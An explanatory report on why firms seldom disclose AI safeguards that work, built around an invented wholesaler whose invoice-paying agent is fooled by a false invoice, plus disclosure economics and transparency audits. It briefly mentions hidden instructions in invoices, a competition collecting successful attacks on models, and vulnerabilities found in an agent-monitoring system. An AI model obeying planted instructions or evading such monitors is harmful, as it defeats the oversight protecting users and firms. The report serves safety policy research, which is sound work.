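# Why organizations underreport the AI safeguards that work for them

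## What it means for a working safeguard to go unreported

An AI safeguard is a technical measure or working procedure meant to stop an AI system from causing harm. Companies that build or use AI systems run many safeguards at once, and over months they can learn which ones catch problems and which only slow staff down. Little of this knowledge leaves the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by a large international group of researchers, notes that developers "vary widely in how much information they share" about their safeguards, and that policymakers have limited information on how well different measures work.

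A developer, or lab, is a company that trains AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A deploying firm uses AI models, usually bought from a developer, in its own products or operations. Some companies are both. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, the EU's AI Act makes a slightly different distinction, between "providers" and "deployers", and a firm that sells an AI system under its own name can count as a provider even if somebody else developed it.

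Developers and deploying firms also use different safeguards. A developer may run an input classifier, a smaller model that reads each request before the main model does and blocks the dangerous ones, and may also train the main model to refuse known attacks. A deploying firm seldom changes the model and instead works on the system around it. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied firms that run AI agents, which are programs built on AI models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The study drew on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in production or in a pilot. One team let its agent write bug reports but gave it no means of changing the live system. Another gave the agent the same access rights as the employee using it. Some systems that served outside customers needed a person's approval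 at critical steps.

Larkfield, an invented wholesaler of kitchen equipment, uses an AI agent to read and pay suppliers' invoices. A thief sends a false invoice in a real supplier's name, and the agent pays it. The finance department then adds a rule that the agent must not pay a bank account Larkfield has never paid before until a clerk has telephoned the supplier and approved the payment. The developer's input classifier also screens invoices for hidden instructions to the agent. Suppose the approval rule works well, but the many other wholesalers that use similar agents and face the same thieves never hear of it.

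### Practice sharing and incident reporting

Larkfield could disclose that its agent paid $48,000 to a thief. Telling others what went wrong or nearly went wrong is called incident reporting. Larkfield could also describe the approval rule and how many bad payments it has stopped. That would be practice sharing, which means telling others which safeguards one uses and how well they work. A country could have excellent incident reporting and still learn almost nothing about the rule.

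Most formal schemes collect incidents, partly because an incident has a date and often a victim, so a legislature can define it and set a deadline for reporting it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, set out the deadlines that developers now face. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable models, gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act allows between 2 and 15 days, depending on severity. A safeguard that works produces no such event, so when a clerk at Larkfield stops a false invoice, no reporting deadline applies. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish how they apply and review their mitigations, but they can describe their approach without reporting its results,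 and the requirement does not cover a wholesaler like Larkfield.

Several bodies now distinguish reporting incidents from sharing information about safety practices. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends adverse event reporting for harms that appear after release, and separately lists safety and security practices among the areas where the public lacks information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of large developers, similarly distinguishes one-way reports to an authority from continuous exchange among many parties.

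Habit also plays a part, most clearly in medicine. *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well within healthcare*, a systematic review, describes incident reporting as a cornerstone of the traditional approach to patient safety, known as Safety-I. A newer school, Safety-II, studies the far larger number of cases in which care goes well. *Seeking systems-based facilitators of safety and healthcare resilience*, a review of incident reports, presents the school's main criticism of the traditional approach, which is that people who ask only what went wrong tend to look for problems to fix, often in the individuals involved, and miss how staff keep patients safe the rest of the time. Some reporting schemes do record successes, and *Implementing Learning from Excellence in a postanaesthesia care unit* followed one that captures episodes of "everyday excellence".

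Incident reports can still be useful. *The Rise of Patient Safety-II* (Carson-Stevens, Donaldson and Sheikh, 2018) acknowledged that few evaluations show convincing reductions in harm from learning from errors, but still considered it worth asking what value that older approach retains. The record in AI is no better so far. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to any observable response or correction. But incident reports can incidentally document safeguards when they describe near misses. If Larkfield reports that it nearly paid a false invoice, it will probably explain that the approval rule stopped the payment.

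### Three grades of "works"

When a company says that a safeguard works, it may mean that the safeguard is in use, that somebody has tested it, or that somebody has shown it to reduce harm in operation. Companies do not always make clear which of these very different claims they are making.

"In use" is the weakest sense of "working". Larkfield's rule is in use as soon as the software stops and waits for a clerk, even if the clerk approves everything without making a phone call. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate AI agents together with the people who oversee them, warns that mandatory human oversight can give false assurance when the reviewers cannot perform the check. It also cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone. That average covers many kinds of task, so it doesn't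 show that approval steps fail in general, but it does mean that a person's presence in the process is very little evidence that a safeguard works.

A company can learn more by testing its safeguard. Larkfield could hire a security contractor to send in 200 false invoices and count how many the clerks stop. If they stopped 184, the rate would be 92 percent. Developers run similar tests on a much larger scale, attacking their own models and asking outsiders to do the same. These tests are necessary, and the results can be sobering. One public competition, which Ziosi and colleagues describe, collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies. But a test result holds only for the attacks in the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update on technical safeguards, points out that models and their uses change so quickly that evaluators struggle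 to test safeguards under realistic conditions. Cost is a further obstacle for firms that deploy AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that most of them cannot afford reliable test coverage of agents that act in many steps.

The 92 percent also doesn't show how many false invoices arrive in an ordinary month, or how many of those the classifier or the bank would have caught anyway. To show that the rule reduces harm, Larkfield needs a comparison. It could introduce the rule at 12 branches in January and at the other 12 in July. Suppose each group makes 30,000 payments in the first half of the year, and 6 go to thieves at the branches with the rule and 21 at the branches without it. The rates are 2 and 7 per 10,000 payments, so the rule seems to have prevented about 15 thefts in six months. With numbers this small, Larkfield would also have to check that the two groups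 of branches were alike to begin with.

Strong evidence that a safeguard prevented harm is scarce. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) observes that reports on deliberate attacks against models rarely include a baseline, meaning a measure of what a motivated person could do with ordinary tools such as a web search. That paper is about how much a model adds to a person's ability to do harm, but measuring how much harm a safeguard has prevented also requires a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues note that monitoring lowers risk only if somebody acts on its alerts in time. A count of alerts is therefore weak evidence of harm prevented. A clean comparison also raises an ethical problem, because the firm must deliberately leave some of its operations unprotected for a while.

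### Three kinds of silence

Suppose now that Larkfield publishes nothing about its approval rule. At least three different situations could lie behind this.

In one case, the finance director has a comparison between branches but withholds it on her lawyer's advice. In another, experienced clerks never ring the number printed on the invoice, because a thief would print his own. They look up the number in last year's contract instead. Most of the rule's value may lie in this habit, but nobody has written it down and the finance director has never heard of it. In the last, Larkfield switched the rule on and the complaints stopped, but nobody measured anything.

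Only withholding is underreporting in the strict sense, because a firm cannot hold back what it does not know. No one has counted how common each is, but there are signs that the other two are widespread. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 75 percent evaluated their agents without a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known right answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparing versions in live use. Among the 31 survey respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74 percent relied on people checking the output. In some trades, teams also learn of mistakes late. One team, whose agent handled insurance approvals, learned of them only through financial losses or delays for patients. The sample is small and leans towards the researchers' own professional networks, and a team without a benchmark may still know a good deal about its safeguards. *AI Security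 Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also cites a broader World Economic Forum survey, in which only 37 percent of organizations had a process for evaluating AI security.

Unwritten safeguards leave fewer traces than written ones. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) looked at how software developers supervise the agents that write code for them, and described rules of thumb that emerge as the developers work. It found that research on oversight was largely disconnected from this practice.

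An outsider can't tell these three cases apart. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions methods that use AI to help people judge a model's answers to hard questions, and says it is not publicly known how much developers use them to train their most advanced models. The developers may be hiding good results, may never have written them up, or may have none. An assessor with access to Larkfield's files could find the report in the drawer, but would have to sit beside the clerks for a morning to discover their habit.

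The difference affects which remedies would work. Legal protection might persuade the finance director to release existing figures, but it would do nothing for a firm that has never counted. The categories also overlap. Charnock and colleagues warn that pressure to publish could discourage developers from examining their own practices too closely, in case they find something they would then have to disclose. A firm that avoids measuring for that reason has not strictly withheld anything, but it has still acted to avoid disclosure.

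### Who could use the knowledge, and what silence costs

A firm that wants to report a working safeguard can tell the public, regulators, peer firms or outside assessors. The public includes customers, investors and journalists, who can reward or punish a firm but seldom need the details. Regulators need to know which safeguards are worth requiring. Peer firms can copy what works. Outside assessors, such as auditors, security testers and research institutes, can check whether the firm's claims are true and look for weaknesses in the safeguard.

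Information that is safe to share with one audience may be unsafe to share with another. If Larkfield announces that its clerks telephone suppliers, a thief can arrange for an accomplice to answer. Charnock and colleagues therefore separate the training that shapes a model's general behaviour, which a developer can usually describe without exposing a specific weakness, from the monitors and classifiers that catch particular violations. For the monitors and classifiers, they propose giving the public a general summary and giving regulators and trusted third parties the details. This seems sensible, but the scheme has no separate channel for peer firms, so the companies that could use the details immediately would get only the public summary.

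When a working safeguard stays private, the other wholesalers lose most directly, because each has money stolen before learning the same lesson. Regulators lose too, because if they can see only that a firm has a human approval step, they are likely to require such steps, including the kind in which the clerk never picks up the telephone. The firm itself loses the corrections that outsiders might have made. Charnock and colleagues give the example of David Rein of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

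An unreported safeguard is not always a loss to other organizations, because it may not work for them. Pan and colleagues found that the tests their teams had built were hard to reuse elsewhere because each was so closely fitted to one firm's tasks. Likewise, a rule that suits a wholesaler may be useless to a bank that makes a million payments a day. Still, when Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, the group ranked better sharing of information and incidents second in importance among all priorities for AI security.

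### Four reasons and three remedies

Larkfield might keep quiet about a rule that works because rivals could copy it without having to learn it themselves. It might also fear liability, since a record of what the rule catches would also show what it misses, and the next victim's lawyer may ask for that record. Contracts with customers and with the developer can require confidentiality, and a firm may need to keep details from thieves. Finally, the public may punish bad news more than it rewards good practice. If a firm reports that it stops 92 percent of false invoices, newspapers may focus on the 8 percent it misses.

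Lawmakers, researchers and companies have proposed three main remedies. A safe harbor protects a firm from some legal consequence if it meets stated conditions, such as disclosing what it knows. Anonymous or pooled sharing removes the firm's name or merges its figures with those of other firms, so that the knowledge can spread without identifying its source. Industry bodies, such as the Frontier Model Forum, let members exchange information under rules they have agreed on beforehand.

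## Economic models of why a firm keeps a working safeguard to itself

The economic theory of disclosure starts from the argument that a firm with good news cannot keep quiet, because its audience would read silence as bad news. In this argument, called unraveling, all firms end up disclosing. Real firms do keep quiet, so economists have since relaxed the argument's assumptions one at a time to work out which firms stay silent. This matters for AI safeguards because an industry that hides its mediocre safeguards is much less worrying than one that hides its best.

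### Why silence should be impossible

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated the argument with a seller of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may not lie but may say as little as he likes. If he announces that a box holds at least six apples, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, since with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller foresees this, so he states the true number. The argument holds even for a monopolist. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman whose buyers assume that anything he withholds is unfavourable to his product.

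Larkfield's clerks stopped 92 percent of the false invoices in the security contractor's test. Suppose many similar wholesalers have run the same test and their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. All of them want investors, who value a firm at one unit for each point of its score. If every firm stays silent, investors assume the average, 50. Larkfield would gain 42 by publishing, so it publishes, and so does every other firm above 50. The firms still silent score between 0 and 50, so investors lower their estimate of them to 25. Firms between 25 and 50 then publish too, the estimate falls to 12.5, and the process continues until every firm with a score above zero has published.

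This works only if the firm knows its score, investors know that it knows, the firm can prove the score for free, publishing doesn't hurt it in any other way, and somebody is willing to pay for a better score. Many models also assume that managers want to raise the firm's current market value. *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001), a survey of this literature, treats that as the most troublesome assumption in the early work. A family-owned wholesaler that never plans to sell shares, for example, has far less reason to publish anything.

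It is hard to prove that an AI safeguard works. Grossman confined his argument to claims that a third party can check cheaply, such as the weight of a diamond. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world doesn't qualify, because nobody can say exactly what "best" means. The claim "Our agents operate under effective human oversight" is more like the doctor's. For such claims, Grossman proposed a warranty against an event that buyers can observe. Larkfield could promise that if its agent sends a supplier's payment to a thief, it will still pay the supplier. Suppliers would then have reason to believe in the safeguard without knowing what it was.

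A firm may still talk about its safeguards when it can neither prove its claims nor back them with a warranty. Verrecchia describes models in which such talk costs nothing and nobody can check it. When the interests of speaker and listener differ somewhat, the speaker gives a truthful but vague message, such as a range instead of a number. The range widens as their interests diverge further, until the message carries no information. These models predict that firms will comment on their safeguards constantly and in general terms.

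Even perfect unraveling would not tell other wholesalers what they need to know. An investor wants Larkfield's score, but another wholesaler wants to know about the telephone call, and Larkfield could have an auditor confirm the 92 percent without ever mentioning the call. One would therefore expect firms to publish results more readily than methods, at least when somebody can check the results.

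### A fixed cost silences the weaker firms

*Proprietary cost* is what a firm loses when rivals, attackers or opponents in court use information it has disclosed. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, a paper on how managers choose what to release, similarly defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of the firm's cash flows. The firm also pays to prepare the information and have an auditor confirm it, whether or not anyone exploits the disclosure.

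In a model that Verrecchia first published in 1983, a firm loses a fixed amount *c* whenever it discloses, however good or bad the news. Let *t* be the score at which a wholesaler is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. If it publishes, investors value it at *t* and it loses *c*. If it stays silent, investors take it for an average member of the silent group, whose scores run from 0 to *t*, and value it at *t*/2. At the margin the two are equal:

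*t* − *c* = *t*/2, so *t* = 2*c*.

With a cost of 10, firms above 20 publish. A firm at 30 keeps 20 by publishing and would be worth only 10 if it stayed silent. With a cost of 40, only firms above 80 publish. Larkfield, at 92, still publishes and would stop only if the cost rose above 46. Suijs (1999), in *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent*, analyzes the same evenly spread case and finds that no firm publishes once the cost reaches half the top score. At that cost, even a firm scoring 100 would keep only 50 by publishing, the same value investors assign to a silent firm.

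In this model, investors know that silent firms are worse on average and mark them down, but not by enough to make publishing worthwhile for the weaker firms. If fixed costs were the main reason firms stay silent about AI safeguards, an assessor with access to companies' files should find that unpublished safeguards are mostly worse than published ones. As costs rose, firms would publish fewer safeguards, and the published ones would be better on average. Finding many excellent unpublished safeguards alongside middling published ones would be evidence against the model.

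A fixed cost of disclosure can keep good firms silent too, if they set their policy before they know their results. Suppose Larkfield must choose its policy before it runs the test, when any score from 0 to 100 is equally likely. If it promises never to publish, and investors believe the promise, they value it at 50 whatever happens. If it decides after seeing the score, and publishing costs 10, it has an 80 percent chance of publishing and so expects to pay 8. Investors value firms correctly on average in both cases, so the second policy is worth only 42. Verrecchia makes the general point that firms often do better by committing in advance than by keeping their discretion. A standing rule such as "we never discuss our security arrangements" may be such a commitment. Because it covers the best results along with the worst, outsiders can infer nothing from a particular silence. But a firm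 with a score of 92 will be tempted to break the rule.

A firm doesn't necessarily disclose more when its audience has other sources of information, either. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, studied several informed parties addressing the same audience. Under some conditions, when disclosing verifiable information is costly, each party discloses less as the others disclose more. If Larkfield expects its bank to publish reliable figures on misdirected payments, it has less reason to pay for its own audit. The audience can even end up worse informed as a result.

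### Doubt about whether a firm has measured anything

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would move the share price without harming future earnings. His answer, in Verrecchia's account, is that outsiders may not know whether the managers have the information. A silent firm might be hiding a bad test result, or it might never have run the test, so investors can't punish it as harshly as they would a firm they knew was hiding something.

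Suppose publishing costs nothing, but only 75 of 100 wholesalers have tested their safeguard. The other 25 have nothing to publish, and their safeguards would average 50 if tested. Tested firms that score below 33⅓ also stay silent, because investors can't tell them from the untested ones. One third of the tested firms, or 25, fall below that threshold, and they average 16⅔. The silent group is then 25 untested firms averaging 50 and 25 tested firms averaging 16⅔, so investors value a silent firm at the overall average, 33⅓. A firm with exactly that score does equally well by publishing or staying silent.

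If only 36 firms had run the test, the threshold would rise to about 44. Twenty firms would publish and 80 would stay silent, 64 because they had no result and 16 by choice. This looks closer to the present state of AI, given that three quarters of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed had no benchmark for their agents. However few firms run the test, the threshold never rises above 50, because a firm that knows it is above average always gains by showing it. Like a fixed cost, doubt about whether a silent firm has run the test protects weaker firms, but Larkfield still gains by publishing.

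Dye's model suggests that a government could increase disclosure without requiring it. If a law required every wholesaler to test its safeguard but let each keep the result private, investors would know that a silent firm had a score, and unraveling would start again. The model therefore predicts that voluntary disclosure will rise wherever testing becomes standard practice. If testing spreads and disclosure does not rise, something other than investors' doubt about whether firms have scores must be keeping firms silent.

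### What would silence the best firms

Firms will hide their best safeguards in particular only if disclosure harms them more as the safeguard improves. This is plausible, because rivals gain more by copying a rule that stops 92 percent of false invoices than by copying one that stops 30 percent, and Larkfield loses more of its lead.

Suppose that a firm loses a share *k* of its score by publishing. A firm with score *t*, at the edge of the silent group, keeps (1 − *k*)*t* if it publishes and is worth *t*/2 if it doesn't. When *k* is below one half, publishing is better at every score above zero, so all firms disclose. At *k* = 0.3, Larkfield loses nearly 28 points and still publishes. Verrecchia sets out a model in which a rival expands its output on hearing good news, and it also ends in full disclosure, although the loss from disclosing varies with the news. A loss that rises with the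 score must therefore also be large to keep firms silent.

When *k* is above one half, universal silence can last because no firm gains by being the only one to publish. At *k* = 0.6, Larkfield would keep about 37 by publishing, while investors value a silent firm at 50. Even a firm with a perfect score would keep only 40, so it stays silent too. Universal disclosure can also last at the same cost. If every other firm published, investors would assume that a silent firm had a score of zero, and Larkfield would rather keep 37 than nothing. Of two industries with identical costs, one could therefore disclose while the other stayed silent. A temporary push, such as a few years of mandatory disclosure, might then have a lasting effect. Both outcomes would still be possible if scores weren't evenly spread, though the dividing line might not be exactly one half.

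Suijs describes Alfred Wagenhofer's 1990 model, in which an opponent, such as a competitor, takes a damaging action only if it believes the firm's value exceeds some level. Suppose a rival will copy Larkfield's safeguard if it believes the score is 70 or more, and that this would reduce Larkfield's value by 60. In one possible outcome, only firms between about 47 and 70 publish. Firms above 70 stay silent to avoid being copied. Their presence in the silent group raises investors' valuation of that group to about 47, so firms below 47 stay silent too. The rival copies none of the silent firms because their average is below 70. Full disclosure is also always possible in Wagenhofer's model, and Suijs notes that the partial outcome exists only for some combinations of values. Where it does arise, an outsider would see only middling safeguards in the public record.

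A small disclosure cost can keep more firms silent when they also face another threat. A fixed cost of 10 alone would silence only firms scoring below 20. Suijs shows that if the same firms also face an opponent who acts on scores above, say, 55 and does at least 40 of damage, it becomes possible that no firm discloses. This is a reason to be careful about claiming that a minor burden, such as the price of an audit, cannot explain why a whole industry says nothing.

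Whether a firm discloses information also depends on how it competes. In Darrough's (1993) *Disclosure Policy and Competition*, firms that compete by choosing quantities disclose nearly all their information about market demand, while firms that compete by setting prices seldom disclose information about their own costs if their products are close substitutes. Larkfield is closer to the second case, because it sells much the same kitchen equipment as other wholesalers and the approval rule lowers its costs by reducing theft. Darrough argues that mandatory disclosure is most effective where firms would like to commit to silence and are least likely to volunteer information. Both conditions hold when firms compete on price and the information concerns costs.

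No single result here deserves too much weight, because Verrecchia warns that the findings are highly sensitive to modelling assumptions and gives competition as an example. More competition leads to more disclosure in some models where firms are deciding whether to enter a market, but to less in others where the firms already compete. It does seem robust that a modest fixed cost or doubt about testing cannot explain why a firm would hide an excellent safeguard that it could easily prove. Only a large loss to rivals or others, or a prior commitment to silence, could explain that.

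### Free riding, and when sharing still pays

In all these models, a firm discloses to impress someone who will pay for quality. Peer firms pay nothing, but they can disclose something in return. Economists who study computer security have modelled this kind of exchange directly, and it resembles the sharing of safety practices more closely than disclosure to investors does.

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each spend money to protect a set of data. Each can share some of what it learns, which helps the other without reducing the sharing firm's protection. If both must share, each can reach a given level of security for less money, so each spends less. Security may rise or fall, depending on how well one firm's spending replaces the other's, but both firms gain overall.

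Without some reward or penalty, though, each firm prefers to free ride, which means benefiting from what others share while sharing nothing itself. Suppose that explaining its safeguards costs Larkfield $1,000 a month and saves a second wholesaler $3,000, and that the same holds in reverse. If both share, each gains $2,000. If Larkfield stops while the other continues, Larkfield gains $3,000 and the other loses $1,000. If the other has stopped, Larkfield still does better by stopping, since it saves the $1,000. Both therefore stop and gain nothing.

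Gordon and colleagues deliberately assumed that a firm's profits don't depend on whether its rival suffers a breach. In their model, free riding can therefore defeat a sharing agreement even between firms that have nothing to fear from each other. A firm that picks up customers after a rival's breach would have a further reason to keep quiet. The model also predicts that sharing schemes without incentives will attract members who take more information than they contribute, and that firms which do share will cut their own security spending.

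*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reached a more hopeful conclusion by including customers in its model. Two competing firms first choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then set prices. Sharing can hurt a firm if the information leaks. The paper cites Next Generation Software Services, which claimed in 2003 that CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting security problems, had passed the company's vulnerability reports to third parties, and then cut ties with the centre. But sharing also raises customers' confidence in the whole industry's products, so both firms sell more, and it reduces price competition between them.

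Under these conditions, sharing and investment reinforce each other. When one firm shares or invests more, the other does too. The gains grow with the size of the firm and with how easily customers can substitute one product for the other. Firms also share more when they join one after another than when they decide at the same time, because the first firm's commitment draws the second in. Even so, Gal-Or and Ghose find that firms left to themselves share less than would be best for society.

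The two models make different predictions about whether firms that share spend more or less on security, which can be observed. They also make different assumptions about what sharing does for a firm. Suppose one wholesaler's AI agent pays a large sum to thieves. If customers everywhere then lose faith in AI payments, every firm benefits when its rivals have good safeguards, and close competition encourages sharing. If customers instead move to the wholesaler with the best record, each firm gains from its rivals' failures, and close competition discourages sharing. Evidence on whether AI incidents damage a whole industry or mainly the firm involved would therefore help to decide which model applies.

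### A ledger for one firm

The table compares these motives for Larkfield, using invented figures in percent of its yearly profit. Publishing the approval rule in full would improve its reputation a little (+0.3) and spare it some of the harm from industry-wide scares, since fewer wholesalers would be robbed (+0.5). But rivals would copy the rule, and Larkfield would lose its advantage (−1.0). It would also face a greater risk of lawsuits (−0.4) and have to prepare the material (−0.1). The table also shows the results under three remedies.

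| | Open publication | Safe harbor | Anonymity | Club |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Fewer industry-wide scares | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Lost edge | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Liability | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Preparation | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Knowledge from other firms | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1.5 |
| **Net** | **−0.7** | **−0.3** | **−0.6** | **+0.8** |

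Larkfield's net payoff from publishing is −0.7, so it keeps quiet, even though publication might save other wholesalers far more than it costs Larkfield. A safe harbor that removed the whole liability risk would raise the payoff to −0.3, and Larkfield still wouldn't publish. With the other numbers unchanged, a firm publishes openly only if its lost edge is below 0.3, or below 0.7 under a safe harbor. Safe harbors should therefore work best for safeguards of modest commercial value and do little for those that give a firm a substantial lead over its rivals.

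Anonymity also removes the liability, but it takes away the credit, and the result is −0.6. If Larkfield instead had bad news to report, and disclosure would lose it 0.3 in reputation rather than earn it 0.3, with everything else the same, open disclosure would come to −1.3. Anonymity would then more than halve the loss. Anonymous schemes should therefore attract more reports of incidents than descriptions of good practice.

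The club looks best because it gives members knowledge, worth 1.5 to Larkfield. This works only if the club can withhold that knowledge from members who contribute nothing, since Larkfield would rather get 1.5 without sharing than 0.8 by sharing. A new club also has little to offer. Larkfield breaks even only when the other members' knowledge is worth 0.7 to it, so somebody has to contribute at a loss first, or an outside body has to pay them to contribute. If the ledger is roughly right, successful clubs will be able to exclude free riders, and working safeguards will spread among their members long before the public learns of them.

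## What AI developers and deploying firms publish about their safeguards

Several groups of researchers score what AI companies publish against a fixed list of questions. These audits are the most direct evidence of what firms disclose, because anybody can look up the same documents. The audits show that most large developers name some of their safeguards, but very few publish evidence that those safeguards work. There is less evidence on deploying firms, but they name dangers far more readily than they explain what they do about them.

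### Developers name safeguards but seldom show results

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most detailed of these audits. A foundation model is a large AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, on which companies build many products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions. Seven companies reported on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed 89 percent of the time. The companies could then contest their scores. The average was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

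Most of the 100 indicators have little to do with safeguards, so readers can learn little about safeguards from the overall score. A few cover the safeguards a developer adds during post-training, when it shapes a model's behaviour after the initial training. Matching indicators cover the model's capabilities and risks. The table shows how many of the 13 companies earned a point on each.

| | Capabilities | Risks | Safeguards |
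|---|---|---|---|
| Lists those it worked on or considered | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Publishes test results | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Publishes the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Twelve companies published tests of what their model could do, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of how well their safeguards worked. Five others, including Google and Amazon, listed safeguards without publishing such tests. No company released what an outsider would need to repeat the tests. Only five companies explained which safeguard was meant to reduce which risk, and an outsider needs that information to decide what a fair test would be.

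These figures cover only whether a safeguard is in use and how it performs in tests. None of the indicators measures whether a safeguard has reduced harm in operation.

The economic models suggested that firms would publish results more readily than methods, provided someone could check them. Developers instead published methods more readily than results. The most likely explanation is that naming a safeguard reveals very little about how it works. A developer loses nothing by publishing the statement "We train our models to refuse dangerous requests," and rivals find nothing in it to copy. The statement resembles the vague but truthful talk that Verrecchia's survey predicts when nobody can check a speaker's claims.

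Wan and colleagues attribute the high figure for capabilities to marketing, since good test results help sell a model. Good results for safeguards should help too, at least with business customers, who take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their products. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored far better overall, averaging 68, but only one of them, IBM, published tests of its safeguards. Business customers may demand more information in general without demanding safeguard test results, or they may get those results privately.

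The large developers may also have little to gain from standing out. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the sample all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low score but have no reason to earn a very high one. If so, one of the conditions for unraveling is missing, because a better score brings them no reward.

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments on AI safety from 15 companies, and Apple joined them a year later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities. Only OpenAI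 and Anthropic showed that they had attacked their own models, or had others do so, in every risk area the commitments named. Only Anthropic showed that it had a programme for detecting threats from its own staff.

The commitments also included sharing information with other companies and governments. All 16 companies belonged to a forum for this purpose, but Wang and colleagues found evidence that the forum shared information about risks in only seven cases. Such exchanges usually happen in private, so they are harder to document than membership.

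The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies' practices as well as their openness. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas using 37 indicators, drawing on public documents and a voluntary company survey. Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

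The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind better grades for information sharing than for any of their safety practices, with a B+ for Anthropic and a B- for the other two. The institute also found that developers had published fuller safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage severe risks. Some of these frameworks lacked measurable thresholds or truly independent audits, so outsiders couldn't tell from them when a safeguard had failed.

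The grades are less useful than the transparency index for measuring how much companies leave unpublished about their safeguards. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator, so a low grade can mean that a company's safeguards are poor, that it describes them poorly, or both. Reviewers also see mostly public documents, so a company that hides an excellent safeguard may receive the same grade as a company that has none.

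Developers disclose even less about AI agents, the kind of system that pays Larkfield's invoices. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), an academic survey of 30 prominent agents, found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information on outside testing for 23. A developer may have tested how the underlying model answers questions, but such a test doesn't show whether safeguards work on an agent's actions, such as sending money or changing files.

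### Signs that public disclosure is shrinking

The average score on the transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Much of that drop may have occurred because the index became harder to score well on. Wan and colleagues introduced 55 new indicators, kept only nine unchanged, and deliberately made some of the others stricter. A company that disclosed the same information in both years could therefore score lower in 2025.

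Changes in participation don't have this problem. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, 74 percent of the companies it approached in 2024 agreed to submit a report, but only 30 percent did so in 2025. The project approached a somewhat different set of companies each year, but Anthropic and Mistral were in both editions and submitted a report only in 2024. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer. Neither answer mentions rivals or attackers, though a company may not give its real reason to a researcher.

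Grades for information sharing in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* also mostly fell between the previous edition (2025) and summer 2026. Of the eight companies in both editions, six received a lower grade and two, Google DeepMind and Meta, a higher one. Anthropic fell from an A- to a B+ and xAI from a C to a D. Small changes may reflect only the judgement of a few reviewers, but a fall from C to D is harder to explain that way.

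Companies may now share privately some of the information they used to publish. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly lead companies to disclose information in private. Partnership on AI is a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups. Its report covers 13 providers and, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), draws on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. If regulators now receive what the public used to read, they may know more about safeguards than before, but peer firms would know less because they rarely receive private disclosures.

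### Deploying firms name risks more often than safeguards

These audits cover AI developers, but no similar index covers the thousands of companies that use AI in their own operations. The best public record is the annual report that every company listed on a US stock exchange must file. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) analyzed more than 30,000 of these filings from over 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned an AI risk rose from 4 percent in 2020 to more than 43 percent in 2024. Companies mentioned legal and competitive risks most often. Many of the passages were generic or gave little detail about what the company was doing to reduce the risk.

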